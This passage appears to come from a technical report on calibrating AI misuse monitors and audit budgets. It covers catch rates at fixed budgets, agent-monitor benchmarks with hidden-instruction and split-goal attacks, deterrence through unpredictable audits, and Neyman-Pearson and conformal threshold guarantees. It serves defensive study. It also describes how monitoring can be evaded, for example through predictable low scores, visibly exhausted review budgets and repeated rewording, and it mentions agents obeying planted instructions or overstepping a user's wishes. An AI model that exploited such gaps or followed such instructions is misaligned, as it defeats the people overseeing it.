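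AI control research also uses similar audit budgets. A budget can cover all flagged items, as this one does, or only the harmless ones. The two are nearly the same when harmful items are rare. In the example, flagging 0.1% of harmless requests sends reviewers 1,046 requests in total on an ordinary day, but about 10,300 during the jailbreak wave.

To exactly meet a budget on all flagged items, the developer has to wait until the end of the day and rank everything that came in. A filter that must act immediately needs a threshold based on earlier traffic, so its queue will sometimes be too long or too short.

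### Comparing monitors at the same budget

With a fixed audit budget, the better monitor is the one that catches more harmful items. A different monitor may have the larger area under the ROC curve. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three language models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. They compared two scores for finding wrong answers. The first was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the second came from a probe trained on the model's activations during that judgment.

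On a set of school-level problems, Qwen2.5's own judgment had an area under the curve of 0.873 and the probe had 0.858, a difference that chance could explain. But when reviewers could check only 5% of answers, the probe found 40.2% of the wrong ones and the model's judgment found 30.8%. At a 20% budget, the two were no longer clearly different.

Gulati and Wunder prove that the area is tied to the average catch rate over every possible budget, from 0% to 100% of items:

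average catch rate = base rate ÷ 2 + (1 − base rate) × area

The average therefore gives an 80% budget the same weight as a 5% budget, although hardly anyone could review 80% of traffic. In the running example, the catch rate averages about 98% across budgets but is 46% at the 0.1% budget.

Catch rates at a fixed budget can be compared only on the same traffic. At 5% review, the probe caught 48.7% of the wrong answers from Gemma 3 on the school-level problems, and 10.1% of those from Llama 3.1 on a harder set. The second result is close to perfect. Llama got 49.4% of the harder problems wrong, so checking 5% of its answers could find at most about 10.1% of its errors. Gemma got only 6.1% wrong, so a perfect probe would have caught 82% of its errors.

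The share of harm among the items nobody reviews follows from the same quantities:

harmful share of unreviewed items = base rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − budget)

For Gemma, using the probe instead of the model's judgment cut the error rate among unreviewed answers from about 4.7% to 3.3%. The probe did better for all three models on both problem sets when 5% of answers were reviewed. But it needed labelled examples from the same problem set. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set and tested it on the other, also changing some model settings, the model's judgment had the larger area in five of six cases.

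### Seventeen monitors at a 10% budget

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic agent sessions, using a fixed budget that let each flag at most 10% of benign sessions. Fourteen were language models with different prompts, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The table gives results for four of the prompts with the model Gemma 4 on the benchmark's two kinds of attack (split-up goals and hidden instructions).

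| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up goals: caught | Caught in time | Hidden instructions: caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation so far | Intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | cannot meet budget | – |
| Whole conversation so far | Agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
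| Quotes another model picks out | Agent's conduct | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks failed on hidden instructions because every session in that part of the benchmark contained one, including the benign sessions, where the agent ignored it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction itself cannot tell those sessions from the ones where the agent obeyed.

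On split-up goals, requiring the first flag to be timely cuts the catch rate by about half or more. Almost all the lost catches were early flags, raised before the agent had done anything the benchmark counts as harmful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email but not yet sending it. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. A reviewer might be glad to see a phishing email before it goes out, so the low figures partly reflect which step the benchmark counts as the first harmful one. Allowing flags up to four messages earlier raised the timely catch rate of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

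A larger audit budget can lower the timely catch rate. It allows a lower threshold, which never reduces the number of harmful sessions caught but can move the first flag to a point before the permitted window. The timely figures in the table use the best threshold for each monitor, chosen on the test sessions. With a threshold chosen on separate benign sessions, the monitor that read the whole conversation and judged actions caught 21.4% of harmful sessions in time instead of 43.3%, and flagged 13.0% of benign sessions instead of 10%.

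The budget also held only for the benchmark's ordinary benign sessions. Pramod and colleagues made another set in which the user pursues a harmful goal but the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions before the refusal. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A company that wants to find malicious users might count them as correct detections, so it has to define "harmless" before it can say whether a monitor met its budget.

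One model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results in the benchmark, and the sessions do not include attackers who adapt to the monitor. The catch rates are therefore better evidence of which monitor is stronger than of how much misuse each would catch in practice.

### When too many items tie at the top score

Some monitors cannot meet a small budget with any threshold. In tests by Pramod and colleagues on split-up goals, a monitor whose prompt included eight example tasks gave 15% of harmless items the highest possible score. A threshold at that score flags all 15%, and a threshold above it flags nothing, so no threshold gives a 2% false-alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues call the 15% a saturation floor. They also tested Gemma 4 with three main prompts on both kinds of attack, and no threshold could meet a 2% budget in five of the six combinations.

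The developer can meet the budget by reviewing 2 in every 15 of the tied items, chosen at random, which brings the false-alarm rate to 2%. If 90% of harmful items also receive the top score, this catches 0.90 × 2/15, or 12%, of them. Reviewing 2% of all items at random would catch only 2% of the harmful items. For a budget on all items, Gulati and Wunder likewise take everything above the cut-off, then fill the remaining places at random from the items tied at it.

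Coarse scores can also leave part of a budget unused. In the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10. When it read the whole conversation and judged intent, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of benign sessions, over the 10% budget, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. A threshold of 10 caught 54.9% of split-up attacks, although the area under the curve was 0.945. Flagging every session that scored 10 and a random 73% of those that scored 9 would have used the whole budget and caught more attacks.

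Random selection treats tied items alike, so a finer score is better where one is available. For most models, Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings of each message, which gives steps of 0.2 instead of 1. They also recommend reporting how many distinct scores a monitor produces. When one model used its whole reply for reasoning and gave no rating, their software recorded the lowest score. The number of distinct scores dropped from 303 to 10, which gave warning of the problem without any labels, and the area dropped from 0.967 to 0.500.

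### Dividing money between monitors and reviewers

A developer can spend money on a better score or on more reviews. A published example shows how to weigh the two, using a probe, a second monitor and an average budget of $1 per harmless output. The probe costs a millionth of a dollar, the second monitor costs $1 and a review costs about $20. The probe scores every output. Outputs with low scores pass, those with middling scores go to the second monitor, and those with very high scores go straight to review.

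spending per harmless output = share sent to the second monitor × its cost + false-alarm rate × cost of a review

The middle band contains 19.6% of harmless outputs, so the second monitor costs $0.196 per output on average. The remaining $0.804 pays to review about 4% of harmless outputs. With this split, the system sends 93.7% of harmful outputs to review.

Running the second monitor on every output would use the whole dollar and leave nothing for reviews. Using the probe alone would leave enough to review 5% of harmless outputs. Running the second monitor only on the uncertain outputs lowers that to 4%, so it is worthwhile if its better ranking of those outputs catches more harmful ones than the extra percentage point of reviews would.

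To find the best division, the developer can try many bands. For each band, they subtract the second monitor's cost and spend the rest on the outputs with the strongest evidence of harm, using the likelihood-ratio rule. They then keep the band with the highest catch rate. Like any budget based on harmless items, this one fails if harm becomes common. If 2% of outputs were harmful, reviewing 93.7% of the harmful ones would raise average spending to at least $1.35 per output.

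How much a monitor reads also affects its price. In a conversation of 70 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads the equivalent of 2,485 messages, about 35 times as many as one that reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because many monitors do not run at every message.

The item most likely to be wrong is not always the best use of an audit budget. Gulati and Wunder also tested extra computation instead of reviews, by having a model solve a problem five more times and take a majority vote. Doing this for every school-level problem raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 answers but spoiling 28 that had been right. Doing it for a random 10% of problems would gain about 0.7 percentage points, and letting the probe choose the problems gained a further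 2.2. A score that predicted which answers the vote would correct could gain more. Similarly, a reviewer wastes time on a suspicious conversation that contains too little evidence to judge.

### Score-based and random audits

Reviewing the highest-scoring requests finds far more harm than reviewing a random sample. In the running example, reviewers who check the 1,000 highest-scoring requests each day see 46 harmful ones. If they chose 1,000 at random, they would see 0.1% of the harmful requests, or about one every ten days.

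Random audits are more useful for detecting large-scale problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes them for AI companies whose models now write most of their code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would answer without AI help, to see whether they understand it. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the work.

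If a share p of the work would fail, one randomly chosen audit finds no problem with probability 1 − p. For n independent audits, the probability that all of them find no problem is (1 − p)^n. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75^17, or 99.2%. Sixteen would fall just short of 99%. To find the number of audits for any detection probability d, solve for n and round up:

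n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

The first three rows match the figures in Bodkin and colleagues, who suggest that 17 audits would be a modest budget for three months. They treat a single failure in 17 audits as a reason for closer scrutiny. It does not prove that a problem is widespread, because even if only 1% of the work would fail, there would be a 16% chance of finding a failure. The last row uses the base rate in the running example. The 20 reviewers would need 46 days to read 46,050 random requests, and would expect to find about five harmful ones. Roughly 4,600 harmful requests would arrive in that time, so finding five would do almost nothing to stop misuse.

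Bodkin and colleagues assume that failures are independent. Choosing each piece of work at random from the whole company largely satisfies this assumption, even if failures are concentrated in a few teams. But suppose a quarter of teams understood none of their work and the rest understood all of it. Auditing 17 pieces of work from one randomly chosen team would then have only a 25% chance of finding a failure. Auditors also miss failures. If they recognised only 60% of them, p would in effect drop from 25% to 15%, and a 99% chance of finding one would take 29 audits instead of 17.

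A developer can combine the two methods, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random and others by signs of risk. In the running example, moving 100 of the 1,000 daily reviews from the highest-scoring requests to a random sample means catching about one fewer harmful request a day, because the lowest-scoring requests in the queue are rarely harmful. But it gives the developer an unbiased sample of all traffic. OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to SecurityBrief, but employees can report only what they notice. A random sample also includes interactions that neither the monitor nor any employee found suspicious.

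### Why unpredictable audits can deter

Audits can also prevent violations by making them a bad bet. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the simplest version. A violator gains G and pays a penalty F if inspected. If the chance of inspection is q, then

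expected payoff from a violation = G − qF

Obeying the rule gains nothing, so a violation is not worthwhile if q is greater than G ÷ F. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, inspecting just over 5% of cases is enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* likewise defines deterrence as making the expected gain from illegal behaviour smaller than the gain from legal behaviour.

In the running example, 1,000 random reviews a day give each request a 0.1% chance of inspection, so the penalty for a single violation would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain to deter it. Someone who can easily open a new account loses little from a ban, so random audits at this rate would hardly deter them. The audits are more of a threat to repeat violators, since reviewers have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of a user's harmful requests if the user sends 1,000.

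Score-based audits deter harmful requests more strongly than random audits do, as long as people cannot predict their scores. An average harmful request has a 46% chance of review, so a penalty a little over twice the gain would be enough to deter it. But anyone who knows that a request will score below the threshold also knows that a purely score-based audit will not review it. Reserving some reviews for randomly selected requests gives every request some chance of review.

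The inspector has incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs C and catching a violator is worth R. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the inspection rate is G ÷ F and the violation rate is C ÷ R. The violation rate does not depend on the penalty, because a harsher penalty leads the inspector to inspect less, until violations are as common as before. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that harsh penalties did suppress violations in simulations of small populations whose members copied successful behaviour, but not when inspectors were extremely scarce.

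An inspector can avoid this result by committing to an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it when violations become rare. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. *Audit Games* (2013) applies it to a hospital that checks whether employees had a good reason to open patients' records. The hospital announces how it will allocate its checks, employees respond, and the hospital does better than in any equilibrium without commitment. A fixed audit budget can work as this kind of commitment if the company does not cut it after a month with few violations.

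The inspector should announce the probabilities but not the particular dates or items, because a violator who knows the date will choose another. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and a violator who can see each inspection happen. With one inspection, four periods and a penalty equal to the gain, von Stengel's formula has the inspector inspect in the first period with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second period, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last. The violator then has no incentive to act while the inspection remains. But there is a 60% chance that it is used before the last period, and the violator is free to act after that. Similarly, if a review team visibly uses up its daily budget by noon, violators are free to act every afternoon.

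Unpredictable audits can check some items more often than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model people who may make false claims to obtain benefits or credit. A false claim has no expected gain when the chance of an audit equals the payment divided by the penalty. If the penalty is $10,000, that chance is 10% for a $1,000 claim and 50% for a $5,000 claim. An AI company could likewise audit a larger random share of the requests that would be most valuable to a malicious user.

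All these models assume that violators know roughly how likely an audit is and care about the penalty. A confused user, or an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, may do neither. Deterrence also requires the audit to come soon enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspection fails in its purpose. For stolen data that can be seconds, in which case a review the next day can lead to a penalty but cannot get the data back.

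## How does the Neyman-Pearson approach limit one error and minimise the other?

The Neyman-Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, sets a ceiling on one error rate and then looks for the rule that minimises the other. The ceiling alone does not determine which requests a filter should flag. For example, a filter that flagged 1% of requests at random would meet a 1% limit on false alarms but catch only 1% of the harmful requests.

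### The lemma and its proof

The best rule depends on how much more common each score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If f₁(s) is the density of harmful requests at score s and f₀(s) is the density of harmless ones, then

likelihood ratio at s = f₁(s) ÷ f₀(s)

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging every request with a likelihood ratio above a cut-off C catches at least as many harmful requests as any other rule with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The developer chooses C so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α. If many requests have a ratio of exactly C, the rule flags a random share of them.

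The proof compares this rule with any rival that also meets the limit. Let A be the requests that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and B the requests that only the rival flags. P₀ is the share of harmless requests that fall in a group, and P₁ is the share of harmful ones. The rival has no more false alarms than the first rule, so P₀(B) cannot exceed P₀(A). Every request in A has a likelihood ratio above C, and no request in B does. Therefore

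P₁(A) ≥ C × P₀(A) ≥ C × P₀(B) ≥ P₁(B)

The rival misses the harmful requests in A and gains only those in B, so it cannot catch more in total.

In the running example the likelihood ratio is e^(3s − 4.5), which rises with the score s, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. A score of 2.326 corresponds to a ratio of about 12. Suppose a developer stopped flagging requests that score between 2.326 and 2.5, which would avoid 3,800 false alarms, and instead flagged enough requests that score just below 2.326 to produce the same number of false alarms. The filter would stop catching about 5.8 harmful requests a day and would catch only about 3.8 new ones.

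A real score may not rise with the likelihood ratio. For example, some attackers might disguise their requests so heavily that they score lower than almost any harmless request. A very low score would then also be a sign of harm, and a single threshold would no longer be the best rule. The developer could still use one to keep false alarms under the limit, but another rule might catch more harmful requests.

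### A quota cuts the same ranking

A quota applies to all requests, whose density is f = πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀, where π is the base rate. The proof above works just as well with f in place of f₀, so the best rule under a quota flags the requests for which f₁ ÷ f is highest. Writing L for the likelihood ratio,

f₁ ÷ f = L ÷ (πL + 1 − π)

This rises whenever L rises, so requests rank in the same order under a quota and a false-alarm limit, and only the threshold differs.

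*Ranking the best instances* proves a matching result for classifiers that must flag a fixed share of items, which it calls a mass constraint. Flagging the top-ranked items gives the fewest total errors. When the number of flags is fixed, each extra catch removes one miss and one false alarm, so the rule with the fewest errors also makes the most catches.

The same ranking serves a developer who puts a price on each kind of error. As Feng and colleagues explain, the rule with the lowest expected cost is another threshold on the probability that an item belongs to a class. For a safety filter, this means flagging a request when

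probability of harm > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

They note that such costs can be difficult or even immoral to assign, which is one reason to set an error limit instead. But every threshold still implies a relative cost for misses and false alarms. The table shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for each rule's threshold to minimise the overall cost.

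| Rule | Likelihood-ratio cut-off, 100 harmful requests a day | Implied cost of a miss | Cut-off, 20,000 harmful requests a day | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quota | 12.0 | 830 false alarms | 127 | 0.4 false alarms |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 11.9 | 840 false alarms | 11.9 | 4 false alarms |
| 5% miss rate | 0.65 | 15,400 false alarms | 0.65 | 76 false alarms |

During the jailbreak wave, a request just below the quota's threshold has a 72% chance of being harmful, yet the filter lets it pass. This makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss or there is no capacity for more interventions.

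### Filters that may abstain

Some filters can also abstain, leaving an uncertain request for a person or a slower model to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to control how often a classifier abstains. A developer can set a penalty for each abstention, limit the error rate on the items the classifier decides, or limit the share of items it leaves undecided.

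Franc and his co-authors proved that all three approaches lead to the same family of optimal rules. The classifier chooses the label with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is above a cut-off. For items exactly at the cut-off, it may have to decide at random whether to abstain. The three approaches differ only in how they set the cut-off, provided that the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty ranks items correctly.

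In the running example, suppose a developer wanted the fewest total errors and allowed the filter to refer 1% of requests to reviewers. The filter would then refer requests that score between about 2.33 and 6.8, block those that score higher and let the rest pass. Hardly any requests score above 6.8, so this rule is almost the same as the 1% quota.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) recommends limiting the abstention rate when nobody can set a precise penalty for abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process referred items. Both conditions often hold for review teams.

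The error rate in the result by Franc and colleagues is usually a share of all decided items, so it depends on the base rate. In the running example, a filter could achieve an error rate of 0.01% on ordinary traffic by passing everything. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, instead limit the errors within each class, with one limit for decided items that are harmless and another for those that are harmful.

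The rule that leaves the fewest items undecided uses two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio, flagging items above the upper one and passing items below the lower one. To keep both error rates at 1%, the example filter would flag requests scoring above about 2.45, pass those scoring below 0.55 and leave about 28% of traffic undecided. That is far too many for human reviewers, but a second classifier could handle them. A single threshold with a 1% miss rate would flag 25% of harmless requests.

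Both limits still hold if the base rate changes. But Rava and Gang's method needs labelled examples of both classes to set the cut-offs, and with limited data it leaves more items undecided than necessary. In a simulation with two bell curves two standard deviations apart, 10% limits and 500 calibration examples per class, it left 42% of items undecided on average. Knowing the distributions exactly would have reduced this to 19%.

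### Why matching the limit on a sample fails about half the time

The lemma assumes that the developer knows how scores are distributed. In practice the developer has only a sample, and the obvious method is to choose a threshold that exactly 1% of the harmless examples exceed. By chance, the sample may contain a smaller share of high-scoring harmless requests than real traffic does. The threshold is then too low and the true false-alarm rate is above 1%. The threshold is about equally likely to be too low or too high, so the developer breaks the limit about half the time.

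In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 items split about evenly between two bell curves. They set each threshold so that the sample false-alarm rate was at most 5%, but only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

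A larger sample shrinks the overshoot but hardly changes how often it happens. With 1,000 harmless examples and a 1% limit, the true rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. In the running example, a true rate of 1.3% means 3,000 extra false alarms a day. A developer might accept that, in which case the simple method is good enough.

Limiting two errors this way is even riskier. In Rava and Gang's bell-curve simulations, a rival method that required only the sample error rates to meet the 10% limits let at least one true error rate exceed its limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs. Complex classifiers can also exceed their limits more than half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues report in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) that neural networks trained to classify molecules exceeded the desired error level in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall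 accuracy was high.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues offer a method that keeps the true error rate under its limit with a chosen probability. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The developer chooses the limit α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability that the true rate exceeds α. To limit false alarms, the steps are:

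1. Split the labelled harmless examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with all the harmful examples.
3. Score the n harmless examples in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, calculate the probability that a threshold at the k-th score would break the limit.
5. Use the lowest rank for which this probability is at most δ, and flag any future item that scores above it.

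The probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. Let t* be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. Nobody knows t*, but each held-out example has probability 1 − α of scoring below it. A threshold at the k-th score is too low only if it lies below t*, which means that at least k of the n held-out scores do. The probability of this is

v(k) = Σ (n choose j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

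The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the classifier. If the classifier is poor, the limit still holds, but the filter catches less. Ties between scores can only make the true probability lower than v(k).

With 1,000 held-out harmless examples, a 1% limit and a 5% tolerance, the algorithm chooses the 996th score as the threshold. Four examples lie above it, compared with ten under the simple method. The next table shows how much this caution increases missed harmful examples in the running example, using the median threshold at each sample size.

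| Held-out harmless examples | Examples above the threshold | Median threshold | Catch rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 2.83 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.60 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 2.39 | 73% |
| Distribution known exactly | – | 2.326 | 75% |

More calibration data lets the developer catch more harmful requests under the same limit. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, repeating the random split and combining the resulting classifiers by vote also reduced misses, but their proof covers only a single split.

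The guarantee requires the examples within each class to be drawn independently from the same distribution as future ones. Fifty requests from one user are not independent, and a new product can change the distribution of harmless requests. Conformal methods also set thresholds from ranked scores, but their basic guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, while the Neyman-Pearson guarantee holds with high probability for the developer's own set.

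### The smallest sample that can support a limit

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest held-out score. Even that is too low if all n scores lie below t*, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The developer therefore needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

| Limit α | Examples needed, δ = 5% | Examples needed, δ = 1% |
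|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

This is the same formula as for random audits. With a 5% tolerance, the minimum number of examples is roughly three divided by the limit. Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many examples, while reducing the tolerance from 5% to 1% requires about 50% more.

These numbers count only held-out examples, so a developer who also uses half of the class's examples for training needs twice as many in total. If the filter's limit is very strict, the developer may have to label a large number of examples, even when they are harmless.

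A tight error limit can be impossible to guarantee when one class has few examples. Tong, Feng and Li applied their algorithm to 6,365 historical observations, of which only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. They wanted to limit the share of such cases that a forecast would miss. Holding out half of the 60 leaves about 30, so the strictest limit they could have supported with 90% confidence was about 7.4%. They suggested a limit of 20%, which would keep the other error rate at or below 40%.

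Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) describe a way to avoid needing a minimum number of held-out cases in *Neyman-Pearson classification*. They assume that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, then calculate the threshold from the estimated averages and spread. One of their examples is a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of the rarer type, where a 5% limit would otherwise need 59 held-out cases.

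This works with any number of examples, but the limit is then only as reliable as the assumption, which is doubtful for safety filters. For example, Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detector gave many harmless prompts nearly the maximum score, which a bell curve fitted to typical harmless traffic would not predict.

### Which labels each rule needs

To limit misses instead of false alarms, the developer runs the same algorithm with the classes swapped. The held-out examples are now harmful ones, and the threshold must be low enough to catch nearly all of them. A 1% miss limit with a 5% tolerance requires at least 299 harmful examples, and with exactly 299 the filter must catch every one.

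| Rule, with a 5% tolerance | Minimum held-out sample | Random requests to label in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% quota | 299 requests of any kind | none |
| 1% false-alarm limit | 299 harmless requests | about 299 |
| 1% miss limit | 299 harmful requests | about 3 million |

The sample has to represent all harmful requests, including those the filter misses, so the developer can't draw it only from the filter's own flags. At a threshold of 2.326, the flags would supply harmful requests much faster, at 75 a day, but all of these requests would score above 2.326. A threshold chosen from them would appear to miss almost no harmful requests while really missing 25%.

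Attacks written by testers are easier to obtain, but the limit then applies only to attacks like theirs. Anthropic's set of 52 real actions that overstepped a user's wishes would have been too small to support a 5% miss limit for auto mode, even if the classifier had caught them all.

Having too few harmful examples also increases false alarms. In the running example, a filter with a 5% miss limit would flag 8.8% of harmless requests if the developer knew the distribution of harmful scores. The algorithm would typically flag about 13% with 299 harmful examples and about 23% with 59. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 59 to 299 would therefore prevent roughly 100,000 false alarms a day.

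*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* tests limits on the miss rate of filters that have no adjustable threshold. These filters are language models that answer only "block" or "allow", so the developer changes their instructions instead. The method generates 20 sets of instructions and uses held-out attacks to calculate an upper bound on each set's miss rate. It keeps the sets whose bound is below the limit and chooses the one that lets the most harmless inputs through.

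With 20 candidates, a bad one is more likely to look good by chance, so the method divides the tolerance by 20. With the study's 10% tolerance, a 1% limit would require at least 230 attacks for one candidate and 528 for 20. A developer who tries several classifiers on one held-out set and keeps the best faces the same problem.

The study used much looser limits of 10% to 30%, and the prompt-injection data sets had 903 and 149 held-out attacks. Still, none of the 20 fixed candidates met the limit in four of the twelve tests, three of them at the 10% limit. A second method, which rewrites the instructions using limited feedback from the held-out attacks, met the limit in all twelve. But on one data set, its filter allowed only 58% of harmless inputs at the 10% limit, compared with 86% at the 30% limit.

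The guarantee holds for a single attempt from the same mix of attacks, with the same judge model. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords a request until one version gets through. When the researchers simulated up to 100 rewordings of 30 attacks, the filter with the 10% limit still missed at most 7%, while one chosen only for accuracy missed 80%. This result is encouraging, but 30 attacks is a small sample.

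For a quota, the umbrella calculation works on unlabelled traffic. With a million recent requests and a 1% quota, the developer would set the threshold to flag about 9,840 of them instead of 10,000, and could then be 95% confident that the long-run intervention rate would be under 1%.

Shekhar and colleagues also use unlabelled examples to set their abstention region, but their proof adds a margin of √(72 ln(4m) ÷ m) for m examples. For a million requests, that is 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the whole quota. Their margin covers every possible threshold at once, which is unnecessary for a developer who needs only one.

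### What mislabelled examples do to the limit

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real databases are wrong. They found that when these mistakes occur at random within each class, the umbrella algorithm still keeps the true error rate under its limit, but it becomes too cautious, which raises the other error rate.

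This happens because some harmful requests are labelled "harmless". They tend to score high, so they look like false alarms and push the threshold up. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, 15% of the items labelled harmless belong to the other class, whose average score is two standard deviations higher. A threshold that appears to give a 5% false-alarm rate actually gives 0.6%, and the catch rate falls from 64% to 30%.

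Far fewer labelling mistakes can matter when the limit is strict. In the running example, if 1% of the calibration examples labelled harmless were in fact harmful, a 1% limit would put the threshold at about 2.67. The true false-alarm rate would be 0.4%, and the catch rate would be 63% instead of 75%. A developer who skipped labelling and treated all recent traffic as harmless would get a threshold of 2.329, the same as under a 1% quota.

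Labelling mistakes in the harmful examples have the opposite effect on the threshold. If 5% of the examples labelled harmful were really harmless, their low scores would reduce the threshold for a 5% miss limit from 1.355 to about 0.74, and the filter would flag 23% of harmless requests instead of 8.8%.

Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating the gap between the apparent and true error rates. If m₀ is the share of truly harmless items among those labelled harmless, and m₁ is the share among those labelled harmful, the gap at threshold c is

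gap = (1 − m₀) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) × (F₀(c) − F₁(c))

F₀(c) and F₁(c) are the shares of examples with each label that score at or below c, so the developer can measure them without knowing which labels are wrong. In the example with 15% contamination in both classes, a threshold of 1.645 has an apparent false-alarm rate of 13.8%. Subtracting the gap of 8.8 percentage points gives the true rate of 5%.

The developer must also supply m₀ and m₁, and should underestimate the amount of mislabelling, because an unbiased estimate will often be too high and the correction then lowers the threshold too far. Yao and colleagues found that such estimates did not keep the error under its limit with the required probability.

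Their result depends on labelling mistakes being unrelated to how suspicious an item looks within its class, but reviewers are more likely to misjudge difficult cases. If they label the highest-scoring 0.5% of harmless requests as harmful, those requests disappear from the harmless calibration set and the threshold falls. A 1% limit then produces a true false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, however many examples the developer collects.

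## What do conformal methods guarantee, and when do they fail?

The umbrella algorithm needs at least 299 held-out harmless examples to support a 1% false-alarm limit with at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Conformal methods need only 99, but their basic guarantee is weaker. It limits the average false-alarm rate across all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so the rate for any one developer may be higher than the limit.

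### From ranks to a threshold

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. For each new input, the method gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The most common version, split conformal prediction, relies on calibration data that the developer kept out of training.

The same reasoning can set a filter's threshold. Suppose a developer has calibration scores for 99 harmless requests and a new harmless request arrives. If the 100 requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, each has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. A threshold at the highest calibration score therefore gives a 1% chance of a false alarm on the new request, whatever the distribution of scores. If the threshold is instead a lower calibration score, with k of the n scores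 above it, the chance is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended this to any bounded measure of error that only falls, or stays level, as the threshold moves in one direction. To limit false alarms to a share α, the developer chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × calibration error + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The calibration error is the share of the n harmless examples that the filter flags at that threshold. To limit misses, the developer uses harmful examples instead and chooses the highest threshold that satisfies the inequality.

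The extra 1/(n + 1) counts the next item as an error in advance. If the developer could add that item to the calibration set, they could choose a threshold with an average error of at most α over all n + 1 items. By exchangeability, the new item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected error at that threshold would also be at most α. The developer does not know the new item's score, so they assume it is an error. This can only make the threshold stricter, which never increases the error, so the limit still holds.

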